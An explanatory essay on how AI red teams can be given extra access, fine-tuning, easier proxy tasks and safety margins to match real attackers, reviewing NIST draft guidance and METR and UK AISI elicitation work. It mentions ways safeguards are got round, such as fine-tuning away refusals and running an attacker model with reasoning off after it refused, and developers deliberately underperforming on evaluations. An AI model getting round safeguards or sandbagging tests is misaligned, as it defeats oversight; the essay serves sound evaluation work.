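# Giving AI red teams extra access, fine-tuning and easier tasks to match real attackers

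## Where a red team differs from a real attacker

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. The most capable models can help with chemistry, biology and computer security, and that help could also be used to build a weapon or break into a network. Developers and government institutes therefore test models for dangerous uses, usually before release, and red-teaming is one of their main methods. A red team is a group of people or AI systems that tries to attack or misuse a model to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The term comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought simulated enemy "red teams". It reached AI through computer security, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recounted in a 2025 post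 about a workshop on AI testing.

A threat actor is the real person or group whose misuse a test anticipates, and may be anything from a lone novice to a state. Red teams rarely match their threat actors, because they tend to have less time, money and freedom. Draft US guidance suggests compensating for this with more access to the model, more resources or an easier version of the task. How much compensation a team needs depends first on what it wants to find out, and then on what it lacks.

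### What the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

A red team may want to know what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. Work on the first question is also called elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of on a task. According to CSET, people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. The distinction matters because compensating for the differences between a red team and a real attacker means something different in each.

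Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do, because a refusal hides whether the model knew the answer. Testers may therefore switch to a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. They may also fine-tune the model, training the finished model further on chosen examples or rewards, or build a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Where the real task would be illegal or too dangerous to carry out, they set a proxy task, a safer or simpler one that stands in for it.

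A red team testing whether safeguards hold has to leave them in place, so it needs other compensation, such as more attempts, a description of how the filters work, or an account exempt from bans. CSET suggests that a test of safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the same model for comparison. If the unguarded version cannot produce anything harmful either, the guarded version's clean record is not evidence that the safeguards work.

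Whether access counts as "extra" also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that malicious actors can then disable outside monitoring and filters and fine-tune away the model's refusals without the developer seeing. A red team that fine-tunes such a model therefore has no more access than a real attacker. If the model stays on the developer's servers, fine-tuning it may be well beyond what most attackers could do.

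### What the red team lacks

Zhang describes threat actors by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed the instructions in 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Comparing the two works gives a fair idea of how far testers differ from real attackers, though neither was designed to measure that difference.

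Red teams and real attackers can differ in both subject knowledge and skill with AI models. A person may have only one of these, like a microbiologist who is clumsy with AI models or a gifted programmer who knows no biology. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed drew on people ranging from the general public to licensed professionals. Even the experts typically worked through a chat window, which limited them to prompting, the lowest step on Zhang's five-step scale of technical skill. Changing the model's weights is the fourth step.

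Attackers often have more time than red teams. Feffer and colleagues found that human red-teamers were given between 30 minutes and two weeks. Some exercises also capped message length (at 30 words in one case) or gave no points to attacks that took too many turns, and one automated method stops after 20 queries. Zhang cites a study of terrorism cases in the United States in which about four in five plots with usable dates took more than ten days to plan. For computer intrusions, Zhang cites a median of 14 days between break-in and detection in 2025, with about 12% lasting more than six months. The intrusion figures exclude preparation time. Zhang treats both datasets as rough proxies, since neither is about misuse of AI.

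Short tests are especially bad at finding attacks that work only occasionally. Suppose each try at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success. A tester with 20 tries will miss the attack about 82% of the time, while an attacker with 500 tries will miss it less than 1% of the time.

A red team may have less money than a real attacker, or more. Zhang reports work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did better on cyberattack tasks when testers let them generate more text, and he concludes that earlier tests with smaller budgets underestimated what an attacker with a model could do. The biggest spender on his scale is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin programme cost roughly $69 million in today's money. But in a study he also cites of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000. A large AI developer can easily outspend such attackers,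 so a lack of money justifies compensating the red team only when the threat actor is rich.

A red team's headcount matters less than its organisation. Feffer and colleagues sort 19 manual exercises by how people worked, and in 14 of them the red-teamers worked individually. One of those 14 had more than a thousand participants. They were a large sample of lone attackers, but they did not form a group with a division of labour. According to Zhang, such a group can run several lines of work at once and keep going after a failure.

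Testers also face legal and ethical limits that real attackers ignore. One set of instructions in the review told security professionals not to carry out destructive actions and to document whether they would have been feasible. Feffer and colleagues met the legal limit when they planned their own experiments. They asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and left those models alone, whereas a criminal would not have waited for permission. Their automated attacker refused to write attacks with its reasoning mode on, so they ran it with the mode off, as a criminal would have done.

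Real attackers also get to practise on live targets. Zhang notes that a patient attacker can scout the victim, wait for a good moment and learn from failed attempts. Most red-teaming looks at a single model in isolation, according to CSET, although what an intruder gains from a model depends partly on the network they are attacking. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the exercises also tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a person could have used it. The reports usually don't compare the results with what the same person could do with an ordinary web search, so they don't measure uplift, which is how much better someone does with a model than with the tools they already had.

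The last gap is that a real attacker can use methods published after the test is over. People keep publishing new ways to get round safeguards, better scaffolds and cheaper fine-tuning recipes. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which says that findings from one moment may no longer describe a model or system after an update. Red-teaming tools also go out of date. When CSET surveyed 23 resources for red-teaming, it found that the ready-made ones rely on fixed sets of prompts, and that many have no active developer to add new attacks. The gap is worst for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. More hours for the red team would help with most of the other gaps but not this one, because testers cannot use methods that do not exist yet.

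### Where the red team is ahead

A red team can have advantages over a real attacker as well as disadvantages. A team that works for or with the developer can get the model before its public release. It may receive a helpful-only version and skip getting past refusals, which could take most of a real attacker's effort. It may know what the filters are designed to detect. Its testers also don't risk arrest or having their project shut down when an attack is detected.

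Feedback is a less obvious advantage for red teams. In several of the automated methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, a second model scores each attempt, and the attacking model uses the score to adjust. A novice who has coaxed a laboratory protocol out of a chatbot has no such scoring, and may not be able to tell whether the protocol is sound or only sounds convincing.

Stronger attackers could also have some of these advantages. Zhang describes a scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks groups that might steal a model's weights, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. A state that stole the weights would have much of what the developer's own testers have.

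### Why a success counts for more than a failure

According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that there is none. A successful attack reveals a weakness, whoever the testers were and however odd their methods, but a failed attack may mean either that there is no weakness or that the testers were too few, too hurried or too restrained to find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that results from benchmarks, the standardised tests that developers run on models, cannot on their own reliably predict how risky a model will be in the real world.

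A red team can also fail because of its briefing. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five open-weight models, keeping the AI attacker fixed except for its written instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). Human testers may respond differently to their instructions, but the result is a good reason to be suspicious of a report that lists few successful attacks and does not include the red team's instructions.

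Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian parliamentarians in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". As a statement about proof that is right. As a statement about evidence it seems a little too strong, because a failure does carry weight when the team was at least as able as the threat actor. The inferences look like this:

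| | Team no more able than the threat actor | Team at least as able as the threat actor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | The threat actor could probably succeed too | A weakness exists, but the threat actor may be unable to reach it |
| Attack fails | Weak evidence about the threat actor | Evidence that the threat actor would fail too |

Most real tests fit neither column. For example, a red team with a helpful-only model and one week has more access than a criminal group but less time. To count as "at least as able", a red team has to match or exceed the attacker on every attribute that matters to the attack, because a surplus in one does not automatically make up for a shortage in another. The main purpose of compensation is to move a test towards the right-hand column, where the red team's failure is useful evidence.

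### Too little compensation and too much

Extra help can under-compensate, leaving the red team less able than the threat actor, or over-compensate, giving it something the threat actor could not get. Developers need to describe the threat actor for anyone to tell which has happened, and their descriptions are often vague. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. Four described no threat actor for either weapons or cyberattacks, and others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The company Magic was an exception, specifying a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, which is enough detail to design a test around.

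Suppose a developer worries about five criminals who would spend three months using its model to break into a hospital's network. Its red team is two people with one week and a copy of such a network. With ordinary accounts, the testers spend most of the week on the model's refusals and get nowhere. They are under-compensated, so their failure is poor evidence about what the criminals could do. The developer then gives them a helpful-only model and, to save time, an administrator's password, and they control the network within hours. Now they are over-compensated, because the criminals have no password and getting one might be the hardest part of the job. Providing only the helpful-only model would have been easier to defend, if the developer had some reason to think the criminals could get past the refusals in three months. The password would have been useful only if the testers had failed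 even with it, because the developer could then have been fairly confident that the criminals would fail too.

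## The US draft guidance that recommends compensation

The advice to compensate red teams comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidelines. Its AI Safety Institute wrote two drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, released in July 2024 and January 2025. The second draft added long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The guidelines are voluntary and mainly address the companies that develop such models.

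NIST treats tests of what a model can do (Practice 4.1) separately from red-teaming of its safeguards (Practice 4.2). The advice on compensation is in Practice 4.2. Its counterpart in Practice 4.1 is elicitation through better prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning.

### What Practice 4.2 asks of a developer

A developer first has to know which threat actor the red team stands in for. NIST asks for a list of threat profiles, each covering a malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how the model would help and how harm would follow. For chemical and biological weapons, it distinguishes states from three other kinds of actor: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It suggests assessing them on scientific skill, available time, ability to get materials, and ability to use AI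 models, including fine-tuning them and bypassing their safeguards.

The developer then compares the red team's expertise, resources and time with the threat actor's. In the 2025 draft, NIST tells developers to resource the team adequately "to the extent possible" and to consider compensating for any remaining gaps. So a developer that can hire a virologist or extend the exercise by a month should do that before looking for substitutes.

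The two drafts describe four kinds of compensation. The simplest is extra resources, such as more time or computing power. The 2025 wording also allows "alternative" resources, which suggests that a developer may make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another, for instance by lending an expert adviser to a team that is short of time. Whether this works depends on the attack, because an adviser can help the team avoid dead ends but can't speed up a task that is mostly waiting.

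Extra access means letting the team do things to the model that ordinary users cannot. In the 2024 draft, NIST supports this item with an endnote citing a paper by Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs without seeing its inner workings. The paper is a good reason to give testers more than black-box access, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much more, because an auditor wants to find as many problems as possible, while a red team standing in for a particular threat actor also needs to know which of those problems that actor could exploit.

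The other two kinds make the task easier, either by lowering its difficulty or by dividing it into steps. NIST explains in an appendix on measurement that dividing a task is useful because a model that does badly on one necessary step will probably do badly on the whole task. Success on one step is much weaker evidence, because the other steps may be harder and somebody still has to join them.

Practice 4.2 also addresses gaps that extra help would not close. NIST asks developers to give the red team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have, and to state what the team does not know about the safeguards. It also suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability. Such waivers would have helped Feffer and colleagues with the closed models they did not test.

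### What changed between the drafts

| | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the exercise | To justify a judgement that a threat actor is unlikely to be able to misuse the model | To find out whether the red team can misuse the model |
| Kinds of compensation named | Additional resources, additional access, lower difficulty, dividing the task | Additional or alternative resources, additional access, dividing the task |
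| Gaps that remain | Account for them when interpreting the red team's result | No instruction in Practice 4.2 |
| Proxy tasks for red teams | Similar enough for reliable inferences, with cheaper and easier tests as an option | At least as easy as the real harm, counting the difficulty that safeguards add |
| How long a result holds | State the period, and assume attackers will have whatever becomes public during it | Consider what may become public about getting round the safeguards |

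The 2025 draft's other changes matter more than its omission of the phrase "reducing task difficulty", which probably changes nothing because NIST still mentions making the task easier "in other ways".

In 2024 NIST advised developers to account for gaps between testers and threat actors in both capability tests (Practice 4.1) and red-teaming (Practice 4.2). In 2025 it kept only the advice in Practice 4.1, which is about how the effort and resources evaluators put into getting the best performance out of a model compare with what a threat actor could put in. This does not clearly cover a red team that had only two weeks to get past a filter.

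Suppose a developer expects criminals to spend three months attacking its filters. It gives its red team two weeks and, to compensate, a description of how the filters work, and the team fails. Under the 2024 draft, the developer would have to say how far the shorter time weakens its conclusion. Under Practice 4.2 of the 2025 draft, it only has to record that the team had two weeks and a description of the filters.

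A developer cannot assume that its compensation was large enough to offset "any remaining gaps". This weakens one defence of the change, which is that compensation is supposed to leave nothing to account for. In both drafts, compensation is also only something to "consider", while the deleted sentence was an instruction.

Elsewhere, NIST's 2025 draft makes up for part of the loss by suggesting that developers leave a margin of safety. The glossary's example is an allowance for the additional time, resources and knowledge that malicious actors may have compared with a red team. In 2024 NIST described the margin as a buffer between the estimated risk and the most risk the organisation would tolerate. The 2025 draft describes it as a buffer between the risk measured before release and the risk the model actually presents, which suits the problem better. But the margin is optional, and it covers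 the red team's shortcomings together with every other uncertainty, so an outsider who reads that a developer left one will not learn how much of it was for the red team's shorter time.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the 2025 draft, lists five main updates. None concerns red teams or how to interpret their results, so we can only guess why NIST dropped the instruction.

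For each exercise, NIST asks for documentation of the red team's goal, composition, expertise, resources, level of access and time. It does not ask for a comparison with the threat actor, or for an explanation of why a particular kind of help was meant to offset a particular gap. NIST did not ask for these in the 2024 draft either, though it did ask for results at varying levels of access and a summary of the strategies the team had pursued.

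### Why a proxy task has to be easy

The new rule on proxy tasks is the clearest improvement in the 2025 draft. If a proxy task is at least as easy as causing the real harm, a team that fails at the proxy would also fail to cause the harm. If the proxy is harder, failing at it is only weak evidence that the team couldn't cause the harm.

That inference is about the red team, and the developer wants to know about the threat actor. To get from one to the other, suppose that ability and difficulty could be measured on a single scale, and that people succeed whenever their ability is at least equal to the difficulty of the task. Call the red team's ability R, the threat actor's ability T, the difficulty of the proxy P and the difficulty of the harm H. The red team has failed, so R < P. The developer wants to conclude that T < H. That conclusion is safe if

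H − P ≥ T − R

The proxy must be easier than the harm by at least as much as the red team is weaker than the threat actor. Suppose the threat actor's ability is 8, the red team's is 5 and the difficulty of the harm is 7. The threat actor can cause the harm, but the red team would fail at a proxy of difficulty 7, which would wrongly reassure the developer. Because the red team is weaker by 3, the proxy's difficulty should be at most 4, so that the red team can succeed and alert the developer to the risk.

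A proxy task exactly as hard as the harmful one satisfies NIST's rule, but it doesn't compensate for any gap in ability between the red team and the threat actor, so it is enough only when the team is already as able as the actor. A weaker team needs an easier task than the rule requires, and how much easier depends on the size of the gap.

NIST also tells developers to account for any difficulty that the safeguards add. For example, a red team might have to extract a laboratory protocol for a harmless microbe in place of a dangerous one. If the filters react only to dangerous microbes, the team never encounters them, so its success is no evidence that anyone could get past them. The developer could extend the filters to the harmless microbe for the test. But if the extended filters were stricter than the real ones, the proxy task might become harder than the harmful one, and the team's failure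 would not be evidence that real attackers would fail.

In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST acknowledges that tasks strictly simpler than the misuse itself are often of limited use, because the best models already match human experts on them. A model that passes such a test might or might not be dangerous, and the developer has to run a more realistic test to find out. NIST suggests using cheap tests to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and turning to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so there are probably fewer tasks that models still fail and that are easy enough for a failure to be convincing.

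For biology, NIST prefers safe proxies that need the same skills as the dangerous task, such as synthesising a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. Its next choice is critical steps of the task or tasks that need similar abilities. A safe proxy that is as hard as the dangerous task gives the most direct measurement, but the developer still has to deal with any gap between the testers and the threat actor in some other way.

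### Comments on the draft and its status

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-partisan science policy organisation, responded to the 2024 version in its *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*. FAS called the framework for red-teaming "particularly robust" because it used independent external experts and suggested ways to offset gaps between red teams and real threat actors. In the 2025 version, NIST kept those suggestions but reduced independence to one of several factors to weigh when choosing a team. FAS also complained that NIST gave no clear criteria for when a risk counts as adequately managed. The same complaint applies to compensation, because NIST gives no criterion for when a gap counts as adequately offset.

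Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford worried about a different error, that capability tests could overstate the danger. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comment on the 2024 draft, they argued that even if a model could help with a weapon, its users might fail to get that help or benefit from it. In that case, giving testers extra help would make the overstatement worse. They wanted developers to check their evaluations against monitoring after release, studies of human uplift and threat models.

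Schuett and colleagues also asked for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A developer writing one has to describe its precautions and explain why they suffice. Requiring this for red-teaming would bring back much of what NIST dropped, because the developer would have to argue that the red team, with its extra help, was a fair match for the threat actor.

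The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) suggested that NIST label a practice "aspirational" wherever technical guidance on it is lacking. That label could reasonably apply to compensation, since NIST recommends it without a method for working out how much to give. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from highly capable AI, focused more on topics outside the draft. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended.

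The comment period on the 2025 draft ran until 15 March 2025, according to NIST. It is unclear whether a final version exists. The best evidence, which is weak, is a March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, that describes the draft as still an active initiative as of 14 August 2025. It does not cover the period from then to October 2026. It is safest to treat the January 2025 text as a draft that developers may follow if they wish.

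### What NIST leaves open

To follow Practice 4.2, a developer must work out how to measure the gap between its red team and real attackers. NIST names the things to compare but doesn't say how to score them, and only time and money have obvious units. It concedes that organisations may be unable to accurately simulate a malicious actor's resources, time, infrastructure or niche expertise. It also says that government agencies know things about threat actors that developers do not. A company working from public information may therefore misjudge the threat actor and compensate its red team for the wrong gap.

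The size of a gap also depends on the attack. NIST's appendix on cyber misuse contrasts an attacker who can debug an attack on their own machine, failing as often as they like, with one who has to get it right against a closely watched remote target. Unlimited attempts would put a red team on equal terms with the first attacker but give it a large advantage over the second.

It is even harder to determine how much help offsets a given gap. The draft's nearest thing to a rule is in its advice on uplift studies. If a study has to fit a project of several weeks into hours, NIST says, its designers should either reduce the scope of the task or increase the available time "proportionally". Taken literally, this means that a project of six 40-hour weeks should be cut to a fortieth of its size to fit into six hours. But difficulty is rarely spread evenly over a project. That fortieth might be a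 routine step that everyone completes or the one step that nearly everyone fails, and the study's results would be opposite depending on which step its designers chose.

Another recommendation in Practice 4.2 offers a way around this problem. NIST asks developers to consider each level of access a threat actor might have, from a limited connection to the model up to its code and parameters, and to find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. The developer adds help in steps instead of guessing the right amount in advance. If the team fails with an ordinary account and with one exempt from bans, but succeeds with a helpful-only model, the developer can ask whether the threat actor could obtain something equivalent. This question is narrower than whether the threat actor could carry out the attack, and evidence about stolen weights or published ways around refusals is directly relevant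 to it. The same approach would work for time or expert advice, though NIST proposes it only for access.

It is still hard to tell when extra help has closed the gap between a red team and real attackers, because a team that fails may have had too little help. In Practice 4.1, NIST suggests comparing test results with how people have been observed to use similar models after release. A developer could extend that to red-teaming by giving the same team, with the same extra help, an older model that criminals are known to have misused. If the team cannot reproduce what the criminals did, the help was too small, and the team's failure against the new model is not reassuring. If it can, the developer has some reason to trust the test, at least for that kind of misuse. The method requires a record of real misuse, which may exist for cybercrime, but NIST notes that historical data on chemical and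 biological attacks are limited.

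## METR's measurement of what further work on a model adds

NIST advises developers to leave a margin of safety but doesn't say how large it should be. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had tried to find out in March 2024, four months before the first NIST draft. It wanted to know how much better a model would do at the same tasks if someone kept working on it after testing ended.

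### The experiments of March 2024

METR built agents from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. An agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it act on its own, for instance by running commands on a computer and reading the output. The tasks tested whether agents could finish practical work unaided. METR (2024) sorted the tasks it had at the time by how long each takes a person. Quick research questions took a few minutes, repairing a Linux server took up to an hour, and replicating a machine-learning paper took between four and 16 hours. The hardest tasks took more than 64 hours.

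METR found that agents improved more from the training OpenAI did after its models' first release than from METR's own additions to the scaffold. METR called its figures for the size of such gains "rough estimates". Both models are long out of date, so those figures are unsuitable as a margin for a current model.

The comparison is still a useful warning to testers. A team that fails to improve an agent has learned only that its own methods don't work, and the developer may have better ones. How much this matters for misuse depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who uses a hosted model benefits from later training only when the developer releases a new version, which the developer can test again. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough skill and money can do the extra training without having to test the result.

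### How the guidelines work

METR published guidelines for elicitation in the same month. Evaluators use a development set of tasks to improve the agent and keep a separate test set for the final measurement, because an agent tuned to particular tasks may do well only on those. METR did not consider secret test tasks a high priority for catching a developer that wanted a low score. A model trained as a chat assistant does badly at long autonomous tasks by default, so such a developer could get a low score by not improving it. Somebody therefore has to check how hard the developer tried to improve the model's performance. METR's suggestions ranged from having outside evaluators do all the elicitation to having the developer make a public statement, which whistleblowers could contradict if it was misleading.

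In the next step, basic elicitation, the team fine-tunes the model, rewrites its prompts and improves its scaffold, checking the results on the development set. It has done enough when another team could not quickly and predictably raise the score on the test set. METR had in mind about a month's work costing less than $2 million. It considered a month without progress by a developer's own team "moderately good evidence" that nobody else would make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, or the whole field may learn how to build better agents.

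The team then runs the agent on the test set several times, because identical runs can give very different results, and reads the transcripts of the failed runs. Some failures are spurious, meaning that modest further work would fix them. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), for example, the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained line breaks or spaces, and METR re-scored them. Other failures are harder to classify. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. It is unclear whether a better prompt would prevent this.

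The final estimate should correct for spurious failures but still count the real ones. Suppose an agent is scored as succeeding in 41 of 100 runs, but the scoring code wrongly rejected four others. The corrected score is 0.45. If the team also excused ten genuine mistakes as fixable with a little more work, it would report 0.55. METR warns about this kind of overestimate in its *Autonomy evals guide*.

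### The safety margin

Even a careful estimate covers only what the testers achieved. The safety margin is an allowance for gains that they did not achieve but others might. Under METR's protocol, a developer adds this allowance to the measured score before comparing it with the level it considers dangerous. If M is the measured score, G the later gain and D the danger threshold, the model stays below the threshold as long as

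M + G < D

If the danger threshold were 0.60, an invented figure, a later gain of 0.15 would bring the model from its measured score of 0.45 to the threshold. A gain of 0.10 would leave it below, at 0.55, and a gain of 0.20 would put it above, at 0.65. The decision therefore depends on the size of the gain, and a developer who cannot rule out 0.20 should take precautions at any measured score of 0.40 or more.

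METR's own score was a length of time, which changes how a margin works. METR divided its tasks into seven levels, each with tasks about four times as long as the level before. It added up the average success rates of the levels to get a total L, and converted that total into a "horizon" in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, L is about 3.3, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If further work raised the success rate by 0.25 at each of two levels, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. A margin on this scale is a multiple of the measured horizon, so a fixed allowance, such as two hours, would be too large for a weak model and too small for a strong one.

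A safety margin serves the same purpose as the easier proxy task in NIST's guidance, so a developer that uses both for the same gap counts that gap twice. If the testers reached 0.45 with a fine-tuned model, that result already includes the gain from fine-tuning, so the margin should cover only what a better or longer fine-tuning effort might add.

The right margin also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. According to METR, a developer that plans to release a model's weights has to allow for fine-tuning that others might do. It can reduce this part of the margin by doing some of that fine-tuning itself, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models for misuse before releasing them. For a hosted model, the margin needs to be enough only until the next test.

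In its later *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, METR judged the risk from further development differently, by extrapolating the trend in models' time horizons over the next six months under aggressive assumptions. It could not rule out a break in the trend, for example through an algorithmic breakthrough. The extrapolation estimates how capable later models will be, so it does not directly measure how much an attacker could add to the model METR tested.

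### Five to twenty times more training compute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a much more definite figure in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025. It wrote that research indicates elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. AISI named no source, but the figure probably comes from a 2023 survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The survey found that most of the techniques it covered improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. AISI therefore presented five and twenty as the ends of a range, when the survey had used them as thresholds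 that techniques exceeded.

Davidson and colleagues measure a technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the ratio C′ / C, where C is the compute used to train a model that is then tested with the technique, and C′ is the estimated training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. On other questions, the largest model Toolformer beat had used seven times its compute.

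The survey only weakly supports a general rule. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They took their data from other researchers' papers, often the ones that introduced the technique, and such papers may favour benchmarks on which it does well. The results also varied widely. Training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction following as much as increasing compute more than 3,900 times would, but brought no gain on many other language tests. Two of the three scaffolding techniques had too little data for an estimate. The third, an agent for writing code, gained more than tenfold on one benchmark but cost about 80 times as much to run.

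The figures are also old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nearly all the techniques date from 2022 and 2023. Several of them, such as instruction training and step-by-step reasoning, are now part of the models that developers release, so a tester can't get the same gain by adding them again. A multiplier measured on small models also may not hold for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes this point about training methods, whose compute-equivalent gain can depend on how much compute the comparison uses. Davidson and colleagues left open whether the gains from their own techniques change with scale.

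The research organisation Epoch AI published a newer estimate of the same type in August 2025, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on three science and mathematics benchmarks. That falls within AISI's range, but it mostly measures what a developer can achieve with further training, and few testers or attackers could have done the same to GPT-4o.

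To turn even a reliable multiplier into a safety margin, a developer would also need to know how fast its own test score rises with training compute. In the invented example, a fivefold increase in compute could raise the score by 0.05 or 0.20, and only the larger rise would cross the threshold.

### Matching the effort to the threat actor

AISI's protocol is more useful for its method than for that figure. It is a checklist for elicitation experiments. Researchers who follow it choose a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into development, and report negative results as well as positive ones. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of institutes like AISI, has since covered elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators.

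AISI also proposes using elicitation to represent different threat actors. These actors differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing they can pay for. A tester could represent a lone novice with plain prompts and a small budget. To represent a criminal group that has a good programmer, the tester could add a scaffold and many retries. For a state, the tester might add fine-tuning, subject experts and a very large budget. This produces a score for each actor, which the developer can compare with the harm that actor might attempt.

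How much elicitation is enough therefore depends on the actor. Maximum effort is right for simulating a state but would exaggerate what a novice could do. AISI's post doesn't assign budgets or skill levels to particular actors, so a developer has to set them from its own threat profiles. It also has to raise them as people publish better scaffolds and the price of computing falls.

### What added effort gains on recent models

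A tester using AISI's approach has to know how a model's score changes with effort. Good measurements now exist for one form of effort, the computing a model may use while working on a task. Testers count it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

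| Benchmark | Subject | Largest budget compared with the usual one | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | About 80 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | About 600 times | 0.3 |

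Extra tokens can help with software, even though the gains on the two software benchmarks were small. Testers already use large budgets there, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved even with a vast increase. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. Adding a flat 12 points for more computing would therefore be wrong for most combinations of model and task.

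Feedback accounts for part of the gain. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and nine without it. Runs without feedback still counted as successes if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The scores therefore suit an attacker who can see at once whether an attempt has worked, as a hacker often can, but are too high for a novice who cannot judge the answers.

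Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. In 2024 METR set its minimum budget at twice the cost of the human labour a task would need, and said that agents generally did not make good use of much larger budgets. That has changed, most clearly in AISI's cyber tests, where giving the best models twenty times as many tokens raised their estimated time horizon from about two hours to 14. A margin based on last year's models may therefore be too small for current ones.

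The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. In 2026, METR compared the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler scaffolds, resampling the results many times to see how often each came out ahead. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's budget from eight million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. So a tester with a decent scaffold may gain little from a more elaborate one, at least on METR's tasks.

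Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a much larger effect. He ran five models with three scaffolds on questions for general assistants, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold. That figure needs some discounting because it excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, and Starace had switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the better scaffolds may have supplied planning the models could have done themselves. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only about six points. But his prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds failed, so testers can't assume the effect will disappear as models improve.

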